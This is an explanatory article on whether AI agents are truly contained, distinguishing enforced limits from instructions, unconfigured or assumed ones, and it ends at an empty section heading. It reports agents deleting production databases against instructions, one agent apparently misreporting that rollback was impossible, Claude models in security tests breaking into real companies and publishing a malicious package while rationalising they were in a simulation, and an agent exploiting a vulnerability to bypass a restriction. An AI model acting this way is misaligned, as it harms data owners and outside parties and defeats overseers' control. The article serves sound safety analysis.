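# Enforced and merely unconfigured limits in arguments that an AI agent is contained

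## What it means to say that an AI agent is contained

An AI agent is a computer system in which an AI model, usually a large language model, pursues a goal by taking actions as well as producing text. Containing an agent means limiting the actions it can take, so that an error, a hostile instruction or a bad goal can cause only limited harm. Companies that build or run agents often defend a deployment by listing what the agent cannot access or do. For example, they may say that it has no internet access, has no password for the payments system, or cannot send email.

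Saying that an AI agent "cannot" do something can mean that a mechanism would block the action if the agent attempted it, or only that nobody has yet given the agent the means and nothing would prevent the action if somebody did. Both kinds of statement can be true when written, but they stop being true in different ways and at different speeds, so anyone judging a claim of containment has to find out which kind it is.

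### How an agent acts on the world

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that can make plans, carry out tasks with several steps and uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files, acting on the web or handing tasks to other agents. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services who works on agent safety, defines an agent more briefly in *Agent Safety is a Box* as something that runs models and tools in a loop to achieve a goal.

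Containment acts on the tool calls in that loop. A language model on its own only turns text into more text, which changes nothing else. Software around the model, called the harness, reads the output and runs any tool it requests. The harness then feeds the result back to the model, which uses it in its next output. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides this loop into gathering context, taking action and observing the outcome. Brooker wants to control the side effects, such as a changed file, a payment or a call to a cloud service, and those come through tools.

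An agent usually needs more than a tool to act. To pay invoices, for example, it needs a program that can submit a payment (the tool), a secret such as a password or access key that the bank's system accepts as proof of authority (the credential), and a connection to the bank (the network route). The payment fails if any one of these is missing. Someone can therefore stop the agent from paying invoices by taking away any of the three, or merely claim that it can't pay them by pointing out that one is absent.

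Tools also differ greatly in how much they let an agent do. A weather lookup does one thing, but a tool that runs whatever program the agent writes can do nearly anything a program on that machine can do, including the work of other tools that nobody installed. Coding agents need such a tool to do their work. An accurate list of an agent's tools can therefore still give a poor picture of what the agent can do.

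### Capability, affordance and permission

The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* has a single entry, "action space", for everything within an agent's reach: its tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with. Containment is easier to judge if the action space is divided up. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, do this in their *Loss of Control Playbook*, which covers how people might lose control of AI systems and how policymakers can prepare.

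A *capability*, in this usage, is something the system can do under ideal conditions, with the best prompting and all the resources it needs. An *affordance* is a resource or opportunity for acting on the world that the system has in its setting, such as internet access or the means to run code or prompt another AI system. A *permission* is an authorisation to do a particular thing with an affordance. A model that has every skill it needs to write and send an email, but no mail account, has the capability but lacks the affordance.

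Affordances and permissions can also exist without each other. In an example from Stix and colleagues, an agent may have access to a social media site, and so can read posts, without having permission to publish any. Or it may have permission to publish but no access to the site, in which case it cannot use the permission until it gets access. Stix and colleagues concentrate on these two factors and the deployment context, meaning the job an agent is given and the environment it works in, because anyone who deploys an agent can decide today where to use it, what to connect it to and what to let it do. By contrast, researchers do not agree on which capabilities would let an AI system escape human control, or at what level.

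Their definition of affordance comes from an earlier Apollo Research paper, *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, which separates three senses in which a system "can" do something. Its *absolute* capabilities are everything it could do given any affordances. Its *contextual* capabilities are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. Its *reachable* capabilities also include what it could do with affordances it could obtain from its present position. In the paper's example, GPT-4 could not add two six-digit numbers, but it could browse the web and find a calculator there, so adding them was a reachable capability. A claim of containment has to be about an agent's reachable capabilities, and an owner who lists its present affordances is describing its contextual ones.

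But neither scheme records what keeps an affordance or permission missing. For example, "no permission to publish" could describe an agent with a read-only account, where the site rejects anything it submits, or an agent with a full account and an instruction not to post.

The same thing happens in Stix and colleagues' longer example, an agent that manages a user's email inbox. They mark two of the proposed affordances and permissions as unnecessary: internet access, since the user can supply what the agent needs, and permission to delete emails, since archiving is enough. Then they narrow what remains. Access to the user's files would let the agent attach any document on the device to an outgoing message, so they suggest limiting it to one folder or requiring the user's approval before each email is sent. These steps are sensible, but "no internet access" could mean that the agent has no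 browser or that the network refuses connections to anything except the mail server, and the owner would mark both the same way on the list.

### What a safety case has to state

A box of that sort may become part of a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The nuclear power and aviation industries used safety cases long before AI developers took an interest in them. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, trace their rise to accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, which led people to doubt the older approach of following fixed design rules. A safety case has to address outcomes, and its reader assumes the system is unsafe until the argument is convincing. Critics say that safety cases can give false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues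 acknowledge this criticism and concede that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work.

A *claim* is a statement about the system that is either true or false. *Evidence* is the material that supports the claim, such as test results, and the *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses these definitions and also sorts claims into types. The *stated setting*, which Buhl and colleagues call the scope, describes the system, its deployment and the assumptions under which the argument holds.

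In a small safety case, the claim might be that an agent cannot send email. The evidence is a list of the agent's tools, which includes no email tool, and the argument is that an agent without an email tool has no way to send email. The setting is one particular machine, with its tools and network connection. The list may be entirely accurate, but the argument is weak because the agent may have some other way to send email. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) calls such a problem a "defeater", meaning a reason why the evidence may fail to support the claim.

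The setting needs more care for an agent than for a chatbot. Buhl and colleagues count who can access the model, and how, among the key elements of the setting. For an agent, the safety case also has to cover what the model can access, which can change from week to week. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) address this in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide for companies that run their own most advanced models in-house. They treat adding a single tool to an already assessed system as a minor change, which the company may simply note in its next quarterly report. They also warn that such changes can accumulate until the system is notably riskier than the one assessed and needs an updated safety case. Both pieces of advice are reasonable, but if the argument depends on the absence of one particular tool, adding that tool could undermine it and still count as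 a minor change.

Delaney and colleagues divide the evidence for safety into means, motive and opportunity. Containment is an argument from opportunity, and they consider such arguments strongest when developers keep testing them adversarially. A *control evaluation* tests whether safeguards hold against a model that testers assume is working against them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes a version for Google DeepMind in which a red team (people who play the attacker) trains or prompts the model to attempt a stand-in for real harm and observes how far it gets. The result of a control evaluation holds only for the access the model had in the test. If a model fails to get data out of a test machine with no network, that is no evidence about the same model on a machine that has one. Delaney and colleagues therefore want security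 tests to give the model the same access it has in actual use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) has a similar rule for human testers, who should have at least as much access as the people they are imitating.

### Four kinds of limit

The next four names are working terms of this reference, not standard vocabulary.

An *enforced limit* is a mechanism outside the agent that blocks an action when the agent attempts it, and that only an authorised change can remove. The "box" in Brooker's title is made of such limits. The agent runs in an isolated environment whose network blocks all traffic except to a single gateway, which controls what tools the agent has and checks each call against fixed rules. In Brooker's example, the gateway caps every refund at the original price and allows one per order, so the owner can work out the most the agent could refund, whatever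 misleading text somebody slips into its input. Brooker builds such products for a living and the post describes them, but the reasoning does not depend on whose product it is. Shah and colleagues reach a similar position from computer security. They would treat the model as an untrusted insider, restrict its access, and confine it to a sandbox, a separate computing environment meant to limit what an agent's code can reach.

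The most important condition is "outside the agent", so a firewall whose settings the agent can edit is not an enforced limit on that agent. An enforced limit can still fail, because mechanisms have flaws and rules have gaps. As an example of a gap, Brooker notes that the approved tools must themselves be built so that nobody can use them to cause unexpected effects.

An *unconfigured limit* exists when an action is impossible only because nobody has supplied the means, and nothing would block it if they did. The invoice agent's lack of a bank credential is an example. Security engineers recommend leaving the credential out as a matter of least privilege, which means giving a system the minimum it needs for its task, and Stix and colleagues recommend it too. But leaving it out puts no rule in place, so no alarm goes off if somebody later adds it.

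An *assumed limit* is one that people believe is in place but have not checked. The term describes their knowledge rather than the machine. Checking shows either that the limit is one of the other kinds or that it does not exist.

An *instructed limit* is a rule that people give the agent in words, such as "do not send email" or "ask before deleting anything." It holds only if the agent follows it. Brooker grants that careful prompting helps agents do their jobs well but thinks it is not enough for safety. People use agents because they solve problems flexibly, and that flexibility makes it hard to guarantee anything about an agent's behavior from inside the agent.

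Two questions sort the four. What would refuse the action if the agent tried it? And who must agree before the action becomes possible?

| Kind of limit | What would refuse the action | Who must agree before it becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced | A mechanism outside the agent | Whoever has authority over that mechanism |
| Unconfigured | Nothing | Whoever is able to supply the means |
| Assumed | Unknown until somebody checks | Unknown until somebody checks |
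| Instructed | Nothing except the agent's own compliance | Nobody, since the action is possible already |

People tend to skip the question of whose agreement is needed to remove a limit. For an unconfigured limit, it is whoever can supply the missing means. That might be a security team with a formal review, but it might also be any user who can paste an access key into a conversation, or an engineer who connects one more service to get a task finished. Stix and colleagues add that a more advanced agent could manipulate a poorly informed user into handing over affordances, in which case the agent itself has a part in the decision. Sorting a limit in this way shows whose decisions a safety case depends on, though it does not settle how much the limit should count in that case.

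### Two agents without an email tool

Two hypothetical agents run on the same model, and neither has an email tool. One, the closed agent, is behind a firewall that blocks all outgoing traffic. This is the strictest form of *egress control*, which restricts the network traffic that may leave an environment. The other, the open agent, has an unrestricted network connection and can write and run programs. Each agent's owner writes the same sentence in a safety case: "The agent cannot send email."

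If the closed agent tries to send an email, the message has to leave the machine as network traffic, and the firewall blocks that traffic whichever program produced it. The missing email tool is irrelevant, because the owner could install one tomorrow and the firewall would still block the messages. The claim that the agent cannot send email is true because of the firewall, and it will stay true until somebody with authority over the firewall decides to allow the traffic.

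Suppose the open agent tries to send an email. An email tool is only a program that talks to a mail service, and this agent can write such a program and has network access to run it. Nothing in its environment blocks the attempt, and nobody on the owner's side has to approve it. A mail service might still block it by requiring an account that the agent does not have or by rejecting the message as spam, but that service is an outside system whose rules the owner did not write and has probably never tested. The claim that this agent cannot send email therefore only looked true. In the terms that Sharkey and colleagues use, sending email is an absolute capability of both agents, since the model is the same, but it is a reachable capability of the open agent alone.

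The open agent's missing tool hardly counts as even an unconfigured limit on sending email, because the agent can already send email without it, only less conveniently. An agent has an unconfigured limit on sending email if it has an open network but cannot run code and has no other tool that can send a message out. That agent cannot send email today, but it will be able to as soon as somebody gives it the tool.

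A reviewer can't tell these agents apart by reading their tool lists or by asking them, since both could truthfully answer that they have no email tool. The reviewer has to look at the network rules and then try to send a message out from inside each environment, or have the model try. The closed agent's owner should name the firewall, its setting, and the people who can change its rules in the safety case. Eventually someone will want the agent to download software and will open the firewall to a short *allowlist*, a list of the only destinations the agent may contact. "Refuses all outgoing traffic" will then be incorrect, and the owner will have to check the sentence about email again.

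## Replit, July 2025: a code freeze that was only an instruction

Replit is an online service where people describe the software they want to an AI agent, which writes and runs the code. In July 2025 the agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, had been building for nine days. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything. The freeze was an instructed limit, because he had only told the agent about it, and the agent could still change the database as easily as before.

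SaaStr counted 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles in the deleted database. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, responded on 20 July in a post that NDTV reproduced. He confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database (the one behind the live app) and wrote, "Unacceptable and should never be possible." He also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem.

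The damage was smaller than it first looked. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually, although the agent had told him that he could not roll the database back. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, the records were real but the app was only a demo, and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work to the episode.

### Eleven warnings and one database

The project's instruction file prohibited the agent from making changes without explicit permission and required it to show Lemkin every proposed change first, heise reports. According to SaaStr, he also repeated the freeze instruction many times, including in eleven warnings in capital letters. Then a database query came back empty, and the agent, without asking, ran a command that wiped the data.

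The command worked because Replit gave each app a single database for previews, testing and live use. An agent that builds an app needs to change its test data, so this agent could also change the live data throughout the freeze. None of the eleven warnings revoked a password or closed a connection. Nothing blocked the command, and nobody had to approve it.

SaaStr admits that it was also at fault, because nobody there had imagined that the development and live databases were the same one. Their separation was an assumed limit, and relying on it may have done as much harm as relying on the freeze. Somebody who knew that every test ran on live data would probably have thought harder about leaving the agent connected to it. According to heise, Lemkin later advised people to be completely sure what data an agent can touch, because it will touch it.

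When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had "panicked" on seeing the empty database. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is correct, and this agent had already been wrong about the rollback. SaaStr calls the false statement about the rollback deception, but also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may simply not have known. The agent's reason for issuing the command hardly matters for judging containment, because the database accepted the command.

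### What separating the databases changed

Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases, improve rollback, and add a planning-only mode in which users could talk to the agent without risking their code. According to heise, his team had begun rolling out the database separation by the time he replied to Lemkin, to prevent a repeat.

When an app had one database, the connection that the agent used for testing also gave access to the customers' records. Each app now has separate development and production databases, each with its own connection, according to *Development and production*, a page in Replit's current documentation. The agent's sessions connect to the development database, and the agent cannot modify the production one. If it needs to look at live data, it uses a read-only copy. If the agent changes the structure of the development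 database, for example by removing a column, the change reaches the production database only when the user publishes the app. Replit flags any change that could remove data and waits for the user's approval.

If an agent ran the July command under this arrangement, it would wipe the development database and leave the customers' records alone. The rule "do not touch live data" is now an enforced limit, so it holds even if the agent forgets it or decides that it doesn't apply.

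The restriction covers only the production database that Replit manages, though, and some apps use another database that their owner connected by hand. Replit also tells owners not to paste the production password into a chat, but doesn't say whether anything would block the agent if an owner did. If nothing would, that part of the protection is an unconfigured limit. The change was also slow to reach everyone. Some apps that users had copied from other apps kept sharing one database, live versions included, until Replit shut those databases down on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Masad's post.

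Some users also disliked the separation of the development and production databases. One, in the Replit forum thread *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, accepted the reasons for it but found the setup "a little annoying" during active development and asked how to go back. Others suggested ways to do it. The separation limits the agent, but the app's owner can undo much of it, and on a service like Replit the owner may be someone who has never managed a database.

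None of this enforces a code freeze. The agent can still rewrite the app's code and its development database after a user has told it to stop. SaaStr complained about this at the time and doubted that a planning-only mode would solve the problem. Replit later released such a mode, called Plan Mode, according to a copy of the announcement on PulseAugur. It counts as an enforced limit only if the software around the model blocks edits in that mode, rather than just instructing the model not to make any.

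### PocketOS, April 2026: a token with too much reach

A similar deletion happened nine months later at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's production database and the backups of the storage volume that held it. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and one request to Railway, the company that hosted the data, and the agent afterwards listed the safety rules it had broken. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April 2026 and records that the agent had been working on a task in the staging environment, a test copy of the live system.

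PocketOS, too, had written rules and an agent with working access to live data. The access came from a token, a kind of credential. Railway offers tokens of different scopes, and the narrowest can be limited to one environment of one project. The agent's token had the broadest scope, covering everything in the account. "The right scope existed," Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote on Railway's blog. If the token had covered only the staging environment, Railway would have rejected the request however the agent interpreted the safety rules.

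Railway's documentation described a 48-hour window for recovering a deleted volume. But the window applied only to deletions that a person made through the website, as a Railway employee explained in *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about another customer's volume, lost on 13 April. Deletions requested by a program were immediate and permanent. Lemkin's backup had survived the deletion of his database, but PocketOS lost its volume-level backups in the request that deleted its data, and got the data back only because Railway was able to recover it. Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs, Tom's Hardware reports. The delay gives the owner two days to notice a deletion, though an agent with a broad token can still delete a database.

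### How often rules stay in the prompt

Incidents at two companies do not show how common the gap is. The best measurement so far comes from Hong, She and colleagues (2026). *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* examines benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks on which researchers compare agents, to find how many safety rules ordinary code could enforce. It calls such code a *symbolic guardrail*, meaning a fixed check on what the agent does, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer before cancelling it. Brooker's cap on refunds is another example. A *neural guardrail* is a second model that evaluates the first and can be wrong in the same ways.

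They began by reviewing 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety. In 61% of them, the designers gave the agent no safety requirements and expected it to know what was acceptable. Another 24% had only broad goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe", without defining "unsafe". Only seven had rules precise enough to check whether the agent had obeyed them.

For the second part they needed precise rules, so they took two of those seven benchmarks, one for an airline's customer-service agent and one for a voice assistant for cars. They added a third, for an assistant that handles medical records, and had language models write its rules. Then they assessed whether code could enforce each rule. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules (74%), and all but five of those needed only simple checks.

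The third part was an experiment. They put all the rules in the agents' prompts and ran the agents with and without the checks. In the runs without checks, they recorded each violation but let it happen, so these runs directly test instructed limits. The table gives the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.

| Agent | Rules that code could enforce | Runs that broke such a rule without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
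|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car voice assistant | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The airline agent broke a rule in 52% of runs with an older model, GPT-4o. The medical agent, running on GPT-5, broke a rule in 62% of runs when simulated users tried to talk it into a violation, or 78% if it had general-purpose web requests instead of a dedicated tool for each job. Violations of these rules fell to zero with the checks on, but only because Hong and colleagues built the checks to reject exactly those actions. The agents also completed at least as many tasks with the checks on. The car assistant clearly completed more, while the airline agent's gain was too small to be statistically reliable. Hong and colleagues suggest this is because a rejected action comes with an error message, which lets the agent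 try something else instead of finishing with the wrong result.

They were surprised by how little the benchmarks' own tools enforced. For instance, the airline's rules forbid cancelling a flight the customer has already taken, but the cancellation tool did not check for this, so the rule held only if the model followed it.

The 74% is an overall figure; the average was 94% for the car assistant and 60% for the medical one, whose rules did not come from a hospital. Hong and colleagues consider 74% a lower bound, since other engineers might find ways to enforce more. But all three agents have narrow jobs and short lists of tools, unlike a coding agent such as Replit's. Among the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents, the review found none with precise rules that applied across tasks. The figure therefore doesn't show that code could enforce three quarters of what people want from a coding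 agent. Still, the rule that mattered most to Lemkin, that the agent must not alter live data, is among the easiest to enforce.

Benchmarks also reflect what researchers care about, which may differ from what companies do. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents at 12 organisations between February and May 2026, then surveyed 80 more. Some teams had held back safeguards that might slow their agents down, and one engineer told them, "For efficiency, we run with our eyes closed."

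Another engineer described an agent that started several thousand sub-agents, copies that each take part of a job. The sub-agents ran out of room in their contexts, lost their instructions and deleted a user's home directory, the folder that holds a person's own files. A model's context is the text it can take in at one time, and an instruction affects the model only while it is in the context. Once the context is full, the software around the model has to drop or shorten something, which may be the safety rule. As far as anyone knows, Lemkin's agent still had the rule in its context when it broke it, whereas these sub-agents had lost theirs but still had permission to delete files.

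In the survey, 80.8% of respondents rated it effective to enforce high-risk rules "below the prompt layer", through restricted access, sandboxes, checks on tool calls and human approval. This figure reflects opinion and doesn't measure how many people use these controls. Most of the interviewees worked at large technology companies, and the home-directory story is one person's recollection. The interviews make it believable that such things happen in ordinary engineering work, but they don't show how often.

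### The case for instructions

One reason to use instructions, even though they fail this often, is that code cannot express every rule. Hong and colleagues found four kinds of rule that their checks could not enforce: how the agent should talk to people, that it should not make things up, that it should follow a procedure in order, and anything that needs common sense. The airline's agent, for example, must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Code could block the compensation tool until the customer types the word "compensation", but a customer who asks for "some money back" would then get nothing. In an automated service, the model has to interpret the request.

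Instructions also help an agent act correctly the first time. An agent that knows it may not cancel a flight that has already flown can tell the customer so, instead of trying, getting an error and starting again. Instructions are quick to give, too. Lemkin could declare a freeze in one sentence, while Replit needed months to separate its databases. By SaaStr's account, the platform had no way to enforce a freeze, so an instruction was the only kind available to him while he kept using the agent.

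An instructed limit, however, can weaken even if nobody edits it. Engineers told Lyu and colleagues that an agent may behave differently after the provider updates the model, even if the team hasn't changed its own code or prompts. Heise reports that Lemkin had apparently switched from Claude Opus 4 to the cheaper Claude 4 Sonnet before the deletion. Nobody has shown that the switch mattered, but it meant that a different model received the same instruction. An instruction can also describe the agent's environment incorrectly, as in Anthropic's 2026 security tests, where prompts misstated the network access. Models also follow each rule less reliably as the list of rules grows, so Hong and colleagues see some benefit in removing a rule from the prompt once code enforces it.

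Enforced limits can also fail. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees described an agent in a live system that spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a vulnerability and got around a restriction on broadcasting messages. The restriction was evidently more than a prompt instruction, since the agent needed a vulnerability to get around it. An agent that had also accepted the rule might not have tried.

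That is an argument for having both, at least for irreversible actions. Hong and colleagues' experiment is some evidence for the combination, since their agents had the full set of rules in the prompt even when the checks were on. They did not test the agents with the checks alone.

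## Anthropic's security tests, January to July 2026: a network wrongly believed to be closed

In a group of security tests that Anthropic ran in 2026, the agents had neither a rule against using the internet nor a mechanism to block it. Anthropic believed that the test environments had no internet connection and told the models so, but they were connected. In seven test runs, Claude models used the internet to break into real systems that had nothing to do with the tests.

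### Why the tests needed a closed network

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, a format also used in computer security training. The evaluator invents a company, sets up its machines on a private network and hides secret information, the "flag", on one of them. The model has to break in and retrieve the flag by any method it can find. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company runs such tests before a release to learn how well the model can hack, and uses the results to design the product's safeguards. Outside companies build some of the tests and help run them, because they can offer more varied scenarios than Anthropic could build alone.

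During these tests Anthropic turns off the safeguards that come with its released models, such as classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block prohibited hacking. With the classifiers on, a test would hardly start, and Anthropic would learn little about the model itself. When Anthropic later ran its current classifiers on three of the incidents, they triggered on the opening instructions, which describe an attack. The models kept their ordinary safety training during the tests.

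The argument for testing without safeguards is that the environment cannot reach the internet, so the model's attacks can hit only fictional machines, even though its task is to attempt cyberattacks and no classifier will stop it. Anthropic acknowledged in July that this depends on containment, writing that such testing "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained."

That reasoning is valid, but it depends entirely on the network being closed. Delaney and colleagues' other two kinds of evidence, means and motive, don't help here, because the evaluator wants the model to be a capable attacker and has asked it to attack. Anthropic had also kept the tests away from its own sensitive internal systems and customer data by running them on dedicated infrastructure. A test range full of made-up companies looked low-risk, as Anthropic concedes, but people outside the company were at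 risk.

### A false statement in the prompt

Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI models, had built the environments. A misconfiguration left internet access on machines that the models used or attacked, and neither company knew until late July. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies but does not say which of them was supposed to close the network.

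The closed network was therefore an assumed limit. To discover this, someone would have had to test every path out, and the paths differed between environments. In one, the model's own machine had direct internet access. In another, Claude Mythos 5 found credentials during the task that let it onto the real internet. In a third, the model could get out through the target machines, which had internet access. Someone who tested only the machine the model started on might have concluded that the last two environments were closed.

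Anthropic also passed the assumption on to the models by stating in every prompt that they had no internet access. No prompt specified which systems were part of the exercise or where the model could look for the flag. The prompts therefore described the network incorrectly and contained no instruction limiting use of the internet.

While a model really has no internet access, it makes little difference whether the prompt forbids using the internet or just says there is none. But if the model finds an open connection, a ban still applies. If it was told only that there is no internet, it has no rule to break, and it has a reason to think that any website it finds is part of the simulation. The false statement may therefore have done more harm than not mentioning the internet.

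### What happened in the seven runs

Anthropic disclosed three incidents, covering six runs, on 30 July 2026. It added a fourth on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. The table combines the two accounts.

| Model | Runs | What it did outside the exercise | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | 1 | Gained administrator access to an outside party's system, collected credentials, and read one person's personal information | The model used up its token budget |
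| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Broke into a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, took credentials, and reached several hundred rows of live data | None of the four runs stopped because the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and used credentials leaked by one system that installed it | The session timed out |
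| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

Anthropic considers the Opus 4.7 incident the most serious in its effects. In the run that it studied most closely, the model also deleted a user's account. The Mythos 5 incident could have been much worse, but PyPI's security systems removed the package within an hour, by which time 15 outside systems had installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One of those companies still lost credentials, and the model used them to get into the company's live database.

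The models broke in with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and found no complex vulnerabilities. Each run was long, though, with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

In three of the four incidents, the model went looking elsewhere after failing to reach its target or find the flag. The research model lost its target when the environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 accidentally knocked its own target off the network, recognised that the task was impossible and tried to end the run with the command for doing so. The command failed because of a second misconfiguration, this time in Anthropic's own test software. Presumably somebody had assumed that the command worked, just as they had assumed that the network was closed. The model tried to give up seven more times before the run ended.

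### How long the break-ins went unnoticed

The earliest of the six runs disclosed in July dated from April. Anthropic began looking for them on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and identified the three incidents the next day. It contacted the affected organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions.

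Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have had internet access. Six runs out of that total is about one in 23,500. Even a rate this low matters because evaluators repeat these tests many thousands of times, and an open route stays open in each repetition.

The review also missed a set of runs that had internet access. Anthropic says it used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, because it wanted to disclose quickly. Staff found the missing runs in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They included the January run by the early Opus 4.6, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic therefore lacked a complete list of internet-connected tests even when it was searching for them after the first incidents came to light.

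It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to security. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

### When the targets looked real

Of the three models in the July account, the oldest, Opus 4.7, recognised that it was inside a real company's systems and carried on. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. The newest, the internal research model, realised that its target was real and stopped without prompting. Anthropic thought this was consistent with more advanced models responding better, but cautioned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

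The September assessment supported that caution. Anthropic restarted the models many times from chosen points in the transcripts, a method called resampling. When the research model was restarted from the point where it had recognised the real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. The most encouraging fact in the July post, that the model backed off in the original run, therefore seems to have been mostly luck.

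Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope, and ran it 150 times to see how often each model took a severely harmful action. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, against 22% for the older Opus 4.7. The rates for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were 31% and 33%, so the models did not get steadily safer with each release on this test. The absolute figures are probably too high, because the automated system that runs the simulation tries to provoke bad actions. The models also took such actions only when they had called some part of the situation fake, which was correct in the simulation.

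Resampling was more informative about why each model kept going. Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that it had found a real website with real users. It treated the company as a legitimate target because the site was reachable from the exercise network and shared the target's name. Open Magazine's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET* says an agent can "mistake ability for permission," and Opus 4.7 did so here. When Anthropic inserted further proof that the company was real, the model continued as before. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of replays with activity against the site from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was reading. A forceful note from the operator stopped it completely.

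Mythos 5's conduct is harder to excuse. Early in the run it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay", but then it decided it was probably in a simulation. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from the run on its own to separate instances of the same model, which judged 79% of the pieces to be likely signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly acknowledged such signs in about 1% of its actions.

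In replays, just as Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, Anthropic added signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model noted this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test in about 45% of replays, the same share as before. It abandoned the upload to the real registry only after reading a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays, it looked for a simulated version of the registry where it could carry on.

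### Operational failure or misalignment

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure." On this view, the models had been misinformed and had acted sensibly on what they knew. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still gave this account when reporting on the September assessment, writing that the false information came about by accident "and the model believed it."

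But by then Anthropic had changed its mind about the second half of that sentence. It conceded that what Claude said about its beliefs did not justify such strong claims about what it actually believed. Anthropic now found two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other was recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. Both had appeared in milder forms in earlier models.

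Much still supports the July view. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The models stuck to their assigned exercise and didn't coordinate with other agents or try to hide what they had done. One of them kept trying to quit. When Anthropic gave the research model a working way to abandon the task, the model used it in every replay within four turns of losing its target.

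But a misleading prompt does not explain why Mythos 5 carried on despite such strong evidence against the prompt. The problem also appeared outside hacking exercises. In simulated software and data work, Mythos 5 tried to cross the edge of its sandbox in 59% of runs, while Mythos 5.1 never did. Anthropic looked for a cause in training and found no definitive one, but it now thinks that removing certain exercises, which teach a model to accept failure and respect boundaries, was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. It had trained versions of Mythos 5 with and without these exercises, and released the one without them because staff found it more usable and the measured loss of alignment seemed small.

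The operational failure is enough to judge containment. The argument for testing without safeguards never depended on the model's good judgment, and a network that blocked outgoing traffic would have protected the outside companies from all four models, including Mythos 5. The alignment findings instead help show what would have been left to rely on once the network turned out to be open.

Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing in its context, in 55% when one of its own turns came in between, and in 40% when three did. Without a reminder, it never stopped at once. This weakening is a problem for limits set by instruction, because the run lasted almost 1,900 actions and its prompt came at the beginning. The test may understate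 what a rule in the opening prompt can do, since the model would have had that rule before it settled on a plan. Anthropic thought in July that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet in the first place, but nobody knows how long the effect would have lasted over such a long run.

All of these results come from Anthropic's study of its own models. AI graders did much of the classification, and staff could not check all of that work. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of all four incidents. METR gets access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and may talk to employees, who are free to share confidential information. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it.

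### Checking that a sandbox is sealed

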